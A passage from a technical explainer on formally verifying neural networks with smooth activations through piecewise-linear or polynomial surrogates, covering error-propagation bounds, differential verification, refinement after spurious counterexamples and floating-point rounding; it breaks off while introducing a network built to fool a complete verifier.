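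### How errors pass through the layers

Schwartz and colleagues derive a bound on the network gap from the unit errors. Consider a neuron with smooth activation f and replacement f̂. The earlier layers contain replacements too, so the neuron's pre-activation is z in the smooth network and a slightly different number, ẑ, in the surrogate. The difference between its two outputs has two parts:

|f(z) − f̂(ẑ)| ≤ |f(z) − f(ẑ)| + |f(ẑ) − f̂(ẑ)|

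The first part comes from the difference in pre-activations and is at most Λ·|z − ẑ|, where Λ is the steepest slope of f. The second part is at most the unit error, e. Since ẑ can fall slightly outside the range of z, Λ and e must also cover the surrogate's pre-activations.

The two pre-activations are weighted sums with the same weights, so they differ by at most the sum of the previous layer's errors, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. This gives the rule for one layer:

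new error ≤ Λ · Σ |wₖ| · (old error of neuron k) + e

Both networks receive the same input, so the first hidden layer has only its unit errors. Applying the rule to each later layer in turn, and then multiplying by the absolute output weights, gives

network gap ≤ Σ Sᵢ·eᵢ

where the sum runs over all neurons. The number Sᵢ measures how strongly an error at neuron i can affect the output, and it depends only on the weights and slopes after that neuron.

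The steepest slope is 1 for tanh, 1/4 for sigmoid, 1.10 for SiLU and 1.13 for GELU. The difference can equally well be split at f̂(z) instead of f(ẑ), which makes Λ the steepest slope of the replacement. For a GELU replaced by ReLU, this lowers Λ from 1.13 to 1, which cuts the contribution of the first layer's errors by a factor of 3.8 in a network with twelve hidden layers.

The derivation assumes that the two networks have the same weights. If engineers retrained the surrogate after swapping its activations, each pre-activation can also differ by

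Σ |wₖ − ŵₖ| · |ĥₖ|

where ŵₖ are the new weights and ĥₖ the surrogate's outputs from the previous layer. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs of size up to 1, moving every weight by 0.001 can add 1 to the difference. Retraining may therefore bring the two networks closer on typical inputs while making the provable gap much larger.

### Two layers and twelve layers

Take a tanh network with two hidden layers. The absolute weights entering each neuron of the second hidden layer sum to 1.5, the absolute output weights sum to 2, and the output has no added constant. The slope bound is 1. If the replacement has a unit error of 0.01, the errors are at most:

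- 0.01 in the first hidden layer
- 1.5 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.025 in the second hidden layer
- 2 × 0.025 = 0.05 at the output

Any inequality that the surrogate satisfies with a margin above 0.05 therefore holds for the tanh network.

With standard hard-tanh, whose unit error is 0.238, the same calculation gives 0.595 in the second layer and 1.19 at the output. Every tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the output lies between −2 and 2. Proving that the tanh network's output is positive would require the surrogate's output to stay above 1.19 on the whole input region, and few properties of practical interest hold by such a large margin.

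The next table extends the example to deeper networks, where the absolute weights sum to 1.5 at every hidden neuron after the first layer. The last column shows how many equal-width pieces between −3 and 3 are enough to keep the gap within 0.05.

| Hidden layers | Gap bound with unit error 0.01 | Unit error needed for a gap of 0.05 | Pieces per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 19 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.0031 | 34 |
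| 8 | 0.99 | 0.00051 | 83 |
| 12 | 5.15 | 0.000097 | 189 |

At twelve layers, the error bound is about 2.6 before the output weights are applied. Two numbers between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2, so the bound is uninformative. Using more pieces reduces the interpolation error, which falls with the square of their number. Each extra layer therefore multiplies the number of pieces needed by only about 1.22, although it multiplies the gap by about 1.5. Even so, 189 pieces at every neuron would make exact verification very slow.

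Whether errors grow with depth depends on the slope bound multiplied by the sum of absolute weights. If this product were 0.8 instead of 1.5, the error in any layer would stay below 5 times the unit error, however deep the network. The product can easily exceed 1 in wide networks. A neuron with 1,000 inputs and weights of ±0.03 has an absolute weight sum of 30, which raises the two-layer gap bound from 0.05 to 0.62.

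### Why the true gap is usually smaller

Schwartz and colleagues point out that their bound isn't tight, and they trace most of the excess to two simplifications.

The gap bound is loose partly because it uses the steepest slope of tanh everywhere. That slope is 1, and tanh reaches it only at zero. If the second-layer neurons in the example always had pre-activations above 1, their slope would be at most 0.42, and the gap bound would fall from 0.05 to 0.033.

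The layer rule also overestimates the error because it uses absolute weights, which ignore cancellation. Suppose ReLU replaces GELU in two neurons that feed a third with weights 0.75 and −0.75. ReLU exceeds GELU by between 0 and 0.170, so the two errors partly cancel and the third neuron's pre-activation is off by at most 0.128. The layer rule allows for 0.255. Lowering ReLU by 0.085 halves its unit error, so in this example the same rule then gives a bound of 0.128.

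The bound also assumes that every neuron has its largest error at the same input. Hard-tanh, for example, reaches its largest error only at its two corners. A large network may have no input that puts all its neurons at their worst points at once.

A loose bound can still show where accuracy matters most. In the twelve-layer example, an error in the first layer adds 86 times as much to the gap bound as an equal error in the last. If the layers are equally wide and unit errors fall with the square of the number of pieces, the best division gives a first-layer neuron about 4.4 times as many pieces as a last-layer one. The resulting gap bound is about 40% smaller than if the same total were divided evenly.

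Schwartz and colleagues tested this idea on 13 networks with learned activation functions, using an average of five pieces per function. When inputs could vary by 0.01 in either direction, allocating the pieces by the weights Sᵢ gave narrower output bounds than allocating them evenly in ten networks, equal bounds in one and wider bounds in two. The bounds for a weather network narrowed from 0.715 to 0.511. So the weights seem to rank neurons reasonably well, even though the bound they produce is too pessimistic.

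### Properties that do not transfer

The property "the output is at least 1 for every input above 1" holds for hard-tanh but not for tanh, which never reaches 1. Hard-tanh satisfies it with a margin of zero, so any gap between the two functions is too large for the margin rule to carry the proof over to tanh. The rule does give the weaker result that tanh is at least 1 − 0.238 = 0.762 on these inputs. This is the best possible constant, since tanh(1) = 0.762.

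Other exact statements about the surrogate fail for the smooth network in the same way. A ReLU's output is never negative, but a GELU's can be as low as −0.170. If all of a surrogate's neurons are on flat pieces, changing the input doesn't change its output. The output of the tanh network it replaces will usually still change a little, but by at most 2E.

A proof about the surrogate's derivatives may not hold for the smooth network, because two functions can be arbitrarily close and still have very different slopes. One property of derivatives is monotonicity, for example that a loan applicant's score never falls when income rises. The output of a single neuron that computes ReLU(x) never falls as x rises. With GELU instead, the output falls as x rises towards −0.75, with a slope as low as −0.129.

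A closer match to ReLU doesn't fix this. The sharpened GELU, G(γx)/γ, gets arbitrarily close to ReLU as γ grows, but its slope at x equals the slope of an ordinary GELU at γx, so it still falls to −0.129 for every γ. Sharpening only moves the decreasing part closer to zero.

A bound proved for the surrogate's local Lipschitz constant may not hold for the smooth network. This constant limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input within a region. In the same example, it is 1 for ReLU and 1.13 for the sharpened GELU, whatever the value of γ.

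Monotonicity still transfers for large enough increases in x. Suppose the surrogate rises by at least s for each unit of increase in x. If x increases by t, the surrogate rises by at least s·t, and the smooth network by at least s·t − 2E. With s = 0.5 and E = 0.05, the smooth network's output rises whenever x increases by more than 0.2. For smaller increases it might fall. This may be enough if x is income in whole thousands, but not if someone needs monotonicity at every scale.

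A full proof has to bound the derivative itself. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, do this exactly for ReLU networks. With one hidden layer, the derivative of the output with respect to an input is

Σ aᵢ·wᵢ over the active neurons i

where wᵢ is the weight from that input to neuron i and aᵢ the weight from neuron i to the output. A MILP solver minimises this sum over the input region, and the network is monotonic if the minimum isn't negative. In a smooth network, each term is multiplied by the slope of the activation at that neuron, which can take any value in a range. A proof about the ReLU sum doesn't cover those values.

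*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) instead computes lower and upper bounds on the derivatives, layer by layer. One experiment uses a network that predicts whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 people, the method varies one feature, such as age or weekly working hours, over its whole range and checks whether the derivative keeps the same sign.

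Derivative properties are easier to carry over if the replacement matches slopes as well as values. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) proves that a network approximating a function can have nearly the same Lipschitz constant as the function, and the proof requires their partial derivatives to be close too.

Scott, Plan and Yılmaz (2026), in *Exact signal recovery from generative priors with sigmoid output activation*, face a related problem. They want to recover an image exactly from a small number of measurements, using a network that ends in sigmoids. For this, they call uniform closeness to the sigmoid "the wrong metric", because it leaves a fixed error even between two images that are almost identical. Their piecewise-linear function f̂ satisfies a stronger condition for any two points u and v in a chosen interval:

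|(f(v) − f(u)) − (f̂(v) − f̂(u))| ≤ c·|f(v) − f(u)|

If the piecewise-linear surrogate f̂ interpolates the smooth activation f on pieces so short that the slope of f changes by a factor of at most 1 + c within each one, then the change in f̂ between any two inputs matches the change in f to within a fraction c. This construction works for any function whose slope is positive and changes smoothly.

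This accuracy requires many more pieces. For tanh between −3 and 3 with c = 0.1, their formula gives 97 pieces, whereas 19 are enough for a unit error of 0.01. Most of the extra pieces go to the nearly flat ends, where the values hardly change but the slope keeps shrinking by large factors. Proving monotonicity for a deep network also requires working out how the slope errors combine across layers, because the condition covers only a single activation.

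### Checking counterexamples

A counterexample found on the surrogate may not violate the property on the smooth network, so it has to be checked there. Suppose the property is that tanh(x) stays below 0.9 for x between 0 and 1.2. With hard-tanh as the surrogate, a verifier may return x = 1, where hard-tanh equals 1. But tanh(1) is 0.762, so the counterexample is spurious. The property holds for tanh, whose largest value on this range is 0.834.

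If we extend the range to 1.5, the verifier may again return x = 1, which is still not a counterexample for tanh. But the property is now false, because tanh(1.5) = 0.905. A spurious counterexample therefore doesn't show whether the property holds for the smooth network.

In *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?*, Baheri and Laguna Peralta (2026) studied networks that predict how a substance such as a pollutant spreads and reacts. To make larger networks tractable to verify, they replaced one input-dependent part of each with a constant. An SMT solver then proved that none of the eight simplified networks ever predicts a negative concentration. They acknowledge that these proofs don't apply to the original networks without a bound on how far the simplified networks differ from them.

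The solver also found four inputs on which a simplified network increased the total mass by more than the allowed 0.05. These were easy to check on the original network. Three were genuine, with increases of 0.25 to 0.63, and the fourth was spurious, with an increase of only 0.02.

A surrogate can be useful for finding counterexamples even if nobody can bound the gap between it and the original network, because checking a candidate on the original takes little compute. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) removes many of a network's weights, uses a MILP solver to look for an input that the smaller network misclassifies, and then tests that input on the original. If the original misclassifies it too, the input is a valid counterexample, however much the two networks differ on other inputs.

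A known gap is sometimes enough to predict the result of the check. If the property requires d to be positive and the surrogate's value at some input is −E or lower, the smooth network's value there can't be above zero, so the counterexample is genuine. The first violation a MILP solver finds may be too small to meet this condition, which is a reason to have the solver minimize d̂ instead of stopping there. If the minimum m is above E, the property holds for the smooth network, and if m is −E or less, the property fails. For values in between, the surrogate is too coarse to decide, but the property still fails if the smooth network violates it at the input the solver found.

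Engineers usually handle a spurious counterexample by refining the approximation and running the verifier again, as Elboher and colleagues do. If the surrogate was made by interpolation, they can run the spurious input through the smooth network and add a breakpoint to each neuron's replacement at the pre-activation they observe. Each replacement then equals the smooth activation at that point. The first layers of the two networks therefore give the same outputs on this input, so the second layers do too, and so on up to the final output. That input can't be a spurious counterexample again, although a nearby one might be.

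This can add a piece to each neuron for every spurious counterexample, so the verifier's problem grows quickly. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), which encloses S-shaped activations between bounds, limits the growth by refining only some neurons at a time, since tightening the bound at a single neuron is enough to exclude the spurious point.

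## How can a verifier account for the difference between the two networks?

A verifier can treat the error of each replaced activation as an unknown and prove the property for every value the error could take. Such a proof applies directly to the smooth network. If the proof fails because the errors are too large, engineers can retry with more pieces. Differential verification instead compares the two networks neuron by neuron to get a tighter bound on the network gap for use in the margin rule.

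### Putting the error into the query

Schwartz and colleagues replace each activation f with a piecewise-linear function f̂ plus an unknown number ε:

h = f̂(z) + ε,  where −e ≤ ε ≤ e

Here e is the neuron's unit error. The verifier has to prove the property for every input in the region and every allowed combination of errors.

The proof covers the smooth network because, for any input, some allowed choice of ε values reproduces that network's output exactly. At each neuron in the first layer, the smooth activation's output differs from f̂(z) by at most e, so some allowed ε equals the difference. The second layer then receives the same numbers as in the smooth network, and the same argument applies there and in every later layer.

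This method can prove every property that the margin rule can prove with a layer-by-layer bound, provided the bound uses the slopes of the replacements. Changing the errors from zero to any allowed values changes the output by at most that bound, so a margin large enough for the rule is also large enough for this method.

Encoding each neuron's approximation error in the solver often proves more than a layer-by-layer error bound, because the solver tracks which linear piece each neuron is on. Suppose hard-tanh replaces tanh, which changes each activation by at most 0.238, and the absolute weights entering a second-layer neuron sum to 1.5. First-layer errors can then shift that neuron's pre-activation by up to 1.5 × 0.238 ≈ 0.36. If its pre-activation in the surrogate is always at least 1.5, the shifted value is still above 1.14. Hard-tanh is flat there, so the shift doesn't change its output,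 and the neuron's total error is at most the 0.238 from replacing its own tanh. The layer-by-layer bound adds the 0.36 anyway and allows an error of about 0.60.

The limits on ε can be asymmetric. GELU is never above ReLU, so if ReLU replaces GELU, ε lies between −0.170 and 0. This halves the range of errors that the solver has to search.

A MILP solver can represent each unknown error ε as a continuous variable, with no extra binary variable. SMT solvers such as Reluplex can also accept it as a bounded real number. Schwartz and colleagues note that tools based on bound propagation would need changes to their code. Making each error an extra input to the network can avoid these changes. Because ε + e is never negative, the ReLU neurons that carry it are always stable and pass it unchanged to the layer that needs it, where a bias subtracts e.

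The inequalities in the paper's appendix need a correction. Each ReLU in the piecewise-linear function takes z − zₗ as its argument, where zₗ is a breakpoint, but the inequalities contain only z. If z ranges from −L to L, then z − zₗ can be as large as 2L. The paper's big-M constant, L, could therefore exclude values that occur, which would make the resulting proof unsound.

Even with a correct encoding, the verifier can fail to prove a true property, because the solver can assign each neuron any error within the allowed range. In the smooth network, the error at a neuron depends on its pre-activation and is zero wherever f̂ touches f, but the solver can still use the largest allowed error there. It can also give opposite errors to two neurons that always have the same pre-activation and therefore the same error. A "sat" answer therefore provides only a candidate counterexample, which engineers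 have to check on the smooth network.

### Dividing the pieces among the neurons

More pieces reduce the errors but slow the solver down. Schwartz and colleagues therefore fix a total number of pieces, B, and choose the number pᵢ for each neuron i to minimise

Σ Sᵢ·eᵢ(pᵢ)  subject to  Σ pᵢ ≤ B

where eᵢ(p) is the smallest unit error that p pieces can achieve and Sᵢ measures how strongly neuron i's error can affect the output. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone has to choose the most valuable items that fit into a bag of limited size. Here the items are the possible numbers of pieces, and each neuron gets exactly one.

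For example, suppose neurons A and B each have a unit error of 0.16/p² with p pieces, but A's error affects the output eight times as strongly. With six pieces in total, the options that give A at least half are as follows.

| Pieces for A | Pieces for B | Bound on the network gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 × 0.0178 + 0.0178 = 0.160 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 × 0.0100 + 0.0400 = 0.120 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 × 0.0064 + 0.1600 = 0.211 |

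Moving one piece from B to A reduces the bound by a quarter, but moving a second makes the bound larger than an even split does.

Problems of this type are NP-hard in general, but they are manageable here because a dynamic program can go through the neurons one at a time and record the best result for every remaining budget. Its running time is proportional to the budget, the number of neurons and the number of options per neuron. In their experiments, Schwartz and colleagues used an integer-programming solver instead.

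The table shows the width of the proved output range for five of the 13 Kolmogorov–Arnold networks tested. Each input can vary by 0.01 in either direction, and the functions average five pieces each.

| What the network computes | Interval arithmetic | Even allocation | Optimised allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessel function (an oscillating curve) | 1.046 | 1.046 | 1.046 |
| Product of two numbers | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.964 |
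| Spherical harmonic | 3.722 | 3.722 | 2.573 |
| Exponential function of four variables | 6.485 | 5.705 | 5.373 |
| Knee angle from prosthetic sensors | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.792 |

The optimised range for the spherical harmonic is 31% narrower than the range from even allocation, the largest improvement among the 13 networks. On the product and knee-angle networks, the optimised bounds are wider than those from either even allocation or interval arithmetic, although the abstract describes them as consistently narrower than those from even allocation. The same two networks are the exceptions when inputs vary by 0.1. The optimised allocation minimises a loose bound on the network gap, so it doesn't always give the narrowest output range.

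With even allocation, running a MILP solver was hardly worthwhile. The solver's range matched the one from interval arithmetic to three decimal places on seven networks and was less than 1% narrower on four others.

Approximation errors probably account for most of the proved range's width. The Bessel network has a single activation function, which learns J₀(20x), where J₀ is the standard Bessel function. For x between −0.01 and 0.01, this function varies by only about 0.01, so if the network learned it well, the proved range is about a hundred times too wide. Five linear pieces can't match all the oscillations between −1 and 1, and the method uses the largest error on the whole curve even when x varies only slightly. This would also explain why increasing the input variation tenfold widened the optimised range by less than 10% on nine of the 13 networks.

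Engineers could avoid this by choosing new pieces for each query, based only on the pre-activations that can occur in that query's input region. A single piece would then be enough for the Bessel network. But they would have to repeat the preparation for every query, whereas Schwartz and colleagues compute the pieces once and reuse them.

That preparation takes longer than the solver on the smallest networks, so for a single query the overhead can outweigh the gain. On the three largest of the 13 networks, it takes a negligible share of the time. Neither allocation is consistently faster to solve, as one would expect, because both use the same number of pieces and so about the same number of binary variables.

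The solver limits how large a network can be verified. The largest network it handled, a weather-forecasting model, has 2,784 activation functions, or about 14,000 pieces at five per function. On a power-grid network with 6,656 functions, the solver exceeded the time limit of 1,000 seconds per MILP problem under both allocations for all but the smallest numbers of pieces.

### Refining when the proof fails

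Engineers can start with a few pieces and refine the approximation only after a spurious counterexample.

Pulina and Tacchella verified small sigmoid networks this way. As Schwartz and colleagues describe it, their method encloses the curve in boxes of equal width p. The sigmoid always rises, so its value on each interval lies between its values at the two ends. The verifier may use any value in that box. If the proof fails, the method reduces p.

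Enclosing a curve tightly takes many boxes. The sigmoid's steepest slope is 1/4, so a box of width p can be as tall as p/4. Keeping every box within a height of 0.02 requires a width of 0.08, or 75 boxes between −3 and 3. Seven straight pieces, each within 0.01 of the curve, enclose it in a band of the same height.

Later tools mostly refine during the search. GenBaB, for example, splits a neuron's range in the current subproblem and leaves the rest of the search unchanged. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that their way of choosing breakpoints could supply splitting points for functions missing from GenBaB's precomputed table, including learned functions. They also describe how to turn their method into a refinement loop by gradually increasing the total number of pieces, but they haven't tested this.

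Refinement always succeeds if the property holds with a positive margin and every round shrinks all the errors. Suppose the margin on the smooth network is 0.01 and the gap bound starts at 0.5. Halving the width of every piece divides the bound by about four, so three rounds reduce it to about 0.008. The surrogate's margin can be smaller than the smooth network's by up to the gap bound, and the unknown errors can reduce it by the same amount again. A proof is therefore guaranteed once twice the bound is less than 0.01. A fourth round achieves this by reducing the bound to about 0.002, but each neuron then has 16 times as many pieces as at the start.

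A similar argument applies to false properties. If the solver minimises the piecewise-linear network's output, the smooth network's output at the returned input exceeds its true minimum by at most twice the gap bound. If twice the bound is smaller than the worst violation, the returned input is a counterexample for the smooth network.

As with branch-and-bound on a smooth network, the loop may never end if the property holds with no margin. For example, a network that adds two neurons, tanh(x) and tanh(−x), always outputs exactly zero, so the property "the output is at least 0" holds with no margin. With 19 equal pieces between −3 and 3, each neuron can have an error of −0.01, and the solver finds an output of −0.02. The smooth network outputs 0 at that input, so the counterexample is spurious. Doubling the number of pieces reduces the violation to about 0.005, and doubling it again reduces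 it to about 0.001. The violation never reaches zero, so each round produces another spurious counterexample.

With a tolerance of 0.001, meaning the output only has to be at least −0.001, 84 pieces per neuron are enough. The solver could also use the identity tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), but a general-purpose encoding that treats the errors as independent loses this relationship.

### Why subtracting output ranges is not enough

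A verifier can bound the network gap by computing each network's output range and subtracting one from the other. This is sound but very loose, because it ignores that both networks receive the same input. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) illustrates the problem with the functions 2.1x and 2x for x between −1 and 1. Their ranges are −2.1 to 2.1 and −2 to 2, so subtracting the ranges allows a difference of up to 4.1. The true difference is 0.1x, which is at most 0.1 in magnitude.

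Joining the two networks into one that outputs their difference isn't enough for ordinary verifiers to bound that difference. Paulsen and colleagues joined two identical copies of a network, whose difference is always zero, and tried to prove with existing verifiers that the difference was small. ReluVal timed out after several hours. DeepPoly couldn't have proved it even with unlimited time, because it never splits the problem into smaller parts.

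Differential verification pairs each neuron with its counterpart and tracks the difference between them. Let h and ĥ be the outputs of paired neurons in the previous layer, and w and ŵ the weights leaving them. If the biases are equal, the next pre-activations differ by

z − ẑ = Σ w·(h − ĥ) + Σ (w − ŵ)·ĥ

The first sum carries forward earlier differences, and the second adds the effect of different weights. If two pre-activations differ by δ, their ReLUs differ by an amount between 0 and δ. For identical networks, every difference stays at zero, so the tool proves in a single pass that the networks agree.

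Paulsen and colleagues also compare a small network with a copy whose weights they rounded to whole numbers. The table shows the bounds on the difference between the two outputs.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the two output ranges | −25.76 | 22.93 |
| Join the networks and analyse the result | −21.36 | 19.13 |
| ReluDiff, first pass | −0.53 | 6.81 |

If the bounds are still too wide, ReluDiff splits the input region, using the difference between the two networks' gradients to choose where. It proved 745 of 842 properties, and no other tool in the comparison proved more than 413. A successor, NeuroDiff, uses finer approximations to handle larger networks.

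These results are for networks with ReLU activations. *DiffRNN* (Mohammadinejad, Paulsen et al., 2020) extended the approach to recurrent networks with sigmoid and tanh activations, including LSTMs. The principle is similar. A sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so two sigmoids whose pre-activations differ by δ have outputs that differ by between 0 and δ/4. DiffRNN computes tighter bounds from the neurons' actual ranges and checks their soundness with dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear arithmetic.

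For two identical recurrent networks, DiffRNN could prove any bound above zero on the difference, while an existing verifier, POPQORN, couldn't prove any bound below 2.0. On compressed networks, DiffRNN's bounds were on average 2.73 times as accurate as POPQORN's, and it was 60% faster. But DiffRNN doesn't refine its bounds, so it can only return "proved" or "unknown".

ReluDiff and DiffRNN compare networks that have different weights but the same activation functions. To compare a network with its surrogate, a tool also has to account for the difference between their activation functions.

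### Networks with polynomial activations

People who run neural networks on encrypted data also need to compare two networks with different activations. The encryption scheme CKKS lets a server compute on data it can't read but supports only a few operations, mainly addition and multiplication, so engineers replace activations such as ReLU and GELU with polynomials. In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) built such networks and proved bounds on how far their outputs can be from those of the original networks.

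A polynomial may follow GELU closely on its intended range but grow rapidly outside it. Engineers usually estimate the range by running sample data through the network, which gives no guarantee for other inputs. When Kern and colleagues set the ranges using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then ran the network on a different collection of digits, 5.2% of the images pushed at least one neuron out of its range. For the larger of two CIFAR-10 networks, 46.7% of images from a separate test set did so after small rotations and noise were added.

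They replace these estimates with proved ranges. Starting from the first layer, they compute a range for each neuron and fit a polynomial to the activation on that range. They then bound the unit error and use that bound when computing the next layer's ranges. To compute these ranges, they put a bounded unknown into the query, as Schwartz and colleagues do, but with the roles of the two networks reversed. Their verifier keeps the original activation and adds the unknown so that the ranges also cover the polynomial network. This lets them use α-CROWN, an existing verifier that can't handle high-degree polynomials.

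Finally, Kern and colleagues bound the difference between the two networks. Like the layer-by-layer bound, theirs adds the unit error to the effect of the difference between the pre-activations, z in the original and ẑ in the copy. But they keep the sign of ẑ − z and use only the slopes the activation can have on the neuron's range, whereas the layer-by-layer bound takes absolute values and the steepest slope.

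Suppose a tanh neuron has pre-activations between 1 and 2 in both networks, ẑ exceeds z by at most 0.1, and the unit error is 0.01. The slope of tanh is at most 0.42 on this range, so the replacement's output can exceed the original's by at most 0.42 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.052. The layer-by-layer bound uses a slope of 1 and gives 0.11.

The tool represents each difference as a linear expression plus an error range, so differences that reach a later neuron with opposite signs can cancel. The linear bounds add some looseness when a difference can be positive or negative. If ẑ − z lies between −0.1 and 0.1 in the same example, the bounds allow the outputs to differ by about 0.017 more than the unit error, even where z = ẑ.

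Splitting on the sign of the difference would remove this extra 0.017. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this when comparing two runs of a single network on nearby inputs. On 817 problems, its method solved more and was faster than methods that split individual neurons. The method is incomplete, so it can still raise false alarms.

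The next table shows the bounds that Kern and colleagues proved. The GELU and ReLU networks were trained separately, and each has its own polynomial copy. The output ranges come from running the GELU networks on sample data.

| Task | Neurons | Polynomial degree | Output range | Proved gap, GELU | Proved gap, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 96 | 27 | −4.5 to 2.9 | 0.000004 | 0.75 |
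| MNIST, four layers | 1,024 | 119 | −18.9 to 25.0 | 0.0003 | 2.93 |
| MNIST, six layers | 1,536 | 119 | −40.3 to 16.7 | 0.046 | 9.34 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | about 1,700 | 247 | −13.9 to 17.2 | 0.93 | 49.08 |
| CIFAR-10, larger | about 3,100 | 247 | −14.7 to 20.3 | 18.64 | 111.40 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 10,300 | 119 | 0.4 to 615.8 | 9.28 | 68.99 |

For the four-layer MNIST network with GELU, a robustness proof for either version also holds for the other if its margin is above about 0.0006, twice the gap. The bound for the larger CIFAR-10 network is useless here because twice its gap is 37, more than the whole range of outputs seen on the sample data.

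Depth seems to matter more than the number of neurons. Going from four layers to six made the MNIST bound about 150 times larger, while the aircraft network has the most neurons but a bound of only 1.5% of its output range. The comparison is imperfect because the networks do different tasks and the aircraft network was trained with a stronger penalty on large weights, which narrows the pre-activation ranges. Kern and colleagues used such penalties for nearly all their networks. They expect loose bounds on deeper image classifiers.

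With high-degree polynomials, fitting a separate polynomial to each neuron's range, rather than using one for a whole layer, made the error at least 4.7 times smaller on an aircraft network and at least 18 times smaller on an MNIST network.

The bounds rely on some numerical calculations that Kern and colleagues did not verify. The bounds also leave out the random noise that encryption adds, which the experiments measured only on sample inputs.

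### Piecewise-linear copies

The same bound should work when the replacement is piecewise-linear. Kern and colleagues' proof requires only that the polynomial stay within the unit error of the original activation, and a piecewise-linear function with a known unit error also meets this condition. Their experiments don't test this case. They include piecewise-linear networks only as the originals, with polynomials as the replacements.

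Differential verification would be especially useful for a retrained surrogate. Adding an unknown to each activation accounts for the change of activation but not for changes in the weights. The formula for z − ẑ includes the weight changes and keeps their signs, so their effects can partly cancel. The two networks still need matching neurons, so if each replacement is a sum of ReLUs, the tool has to compare the whole sum with the smooth activation.

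The very small gaps in the GELU column would be hard to achieve with piecewise-linear copies. Because GELU is smooth, the error of a polynomial approximation falls very quickly as the degree rises. The error of a piecewise-linear approximation falls only with the inverse square of the number of pieces, and keeping each neuron's error to 0.000001 between −3 and 3 would take about 1,900 equal pieces. An exact verifier needs each neuron to have far fewer pieces, so even with a tight differential bound, a proof about the surrogate will usually need a much larger margin.

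## What can still separate the verified network from the deployed one?

Deploying the surrogate removes the need to bound the gap between it and the smooth network, but other differences remain. Solvers usually treat numbers as exact, while deployed programs round them. The file that the verifier reads may not match the code that runs, and the program may receive inputs outside the region that the proof covers. If the smooth network is deployed instead, its weights also differ from those of a retrained or distilled surrogate.

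### Retrained and distilled surrogates

Retraining a surrogate loosens the provable bound on the gap between it and the smooth network, but each of its neurons still has a counterpart in the smooth network. A distilled surrogate may have fewer layers or neurons than the original. If it does, the neurons no longer match up, so neither the layer-by-layer bound nor differential verification applies.

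Agreement on test data can't replace these bounds. If two classifiers agree on 10,000 randomly chosen inputs, they may still disagree on up to about 0.03% of inputs from the same distribution (at 95% confidence), and one such input can invalidate a proof.

Tests do give a bound if engineers also know how fast each network's output can change. Suppose that neither output changes by more than 5 per unit of change in the inputs, and that the networks differ by at most δ at every point of a grid. If every input is within 0.005 of a grid point, the network gap is at most

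δ + (5 + 5) × 0.005 = δ + 0.05

The grid needs 10,000 points for two inputs between 0 and 1 and 10²⁰ points for ten such inputs, so the method works only for very small input spaces.

### A surrogate checked on a finite domain

Language models read tokens, so the inputs of interest can form a finite set. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) used such sets to test explanations of two circuits, parts of a transformer that each perform one task. One tracks quotation marks and the other counts brackets.

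The circuits were hard to encode for a solver, so Somani trained a small ReLU network to reproduce each circuit's choices. He also searched a restricted programming language for a short program that explained those choices. He then used a solver to look for an input on which the program and the ReLU network made different choices.

Both programs agreed with all the data used to select them. The solver proved that the bracket program always matches its surrogate on the chosen domain, but it found that the quote program differs from its surrogate on the input [2, 0, 2], where 2 stands for an exclamation mark and 0 for a double quotation mark. The program outputs a double quotation mark, while the surrogate and the circuit both output a single one. The program's output looks correct for closing the quotation, so the circuit may have an error that the program doesn't reproduce.

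The solver compares the program with the surrogate on every input in a bounded set of these abstract inputs. Somani compared the surrogate with the circuit on the same set. If the surrogate and circuit agree on every input in the set, the bracket proof also holds for the circuit on that set, but not for longer or different inputs. The quote program could fit all the data used to select the programs and still be wrong because that data covered only some of the possible inputs.

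On the quote counterexample, the circuit itself gives a different output from the program, so the counterexample holds regardless of how well the surrogate matches the circuit on other inputs. The counterexample rules out only the type of program that Somani searched for, so a different program might still explain the circuit.

Comparing the two networks on every possible input is impossible for most image classifiers. Even if each of 784 pixels could take only three values, there would be about 10³⁷⁴ images to check.

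### Rounding in ordinary networks

Most networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, and subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, whereas subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can invalidate proofs about normally trained ReLU networks. They took images that MIPVerify, the MILP-based verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, had proved robust, and darkened each one until the proof only just succeeded. Within the region covered by each proof, they then found the input closest to changing the network's answer and added tiny random changes to it.

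The search produced a misclassified image in 82 of 320 cases (64 images, each tested with five ways of computing the network's convolutions). The implementation made a large difference on CIFAR-10, where the search succeeded for six of 32 images with one GPU implementation and for 25 with another that is faster but less accurate.

These failures occur where the margin is almost zero. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) looked for failures on ordinary test images instead. The certifier it tested computes in exact fractions and uses a bound on how fast the network's output can change. For three normally trained ReLU classifiers, the search found no counterexample within the standard distance of any certified test image. The search can miss counterexamples, but the result suggests that rounding rarely matters for such networks at 32-bit precision.

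### Networks built to defeat a proof

Someone who controls the weights can make rounding errors much more damaging. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network around a neuron that computes

max(ω·b − ω + 1, 0)

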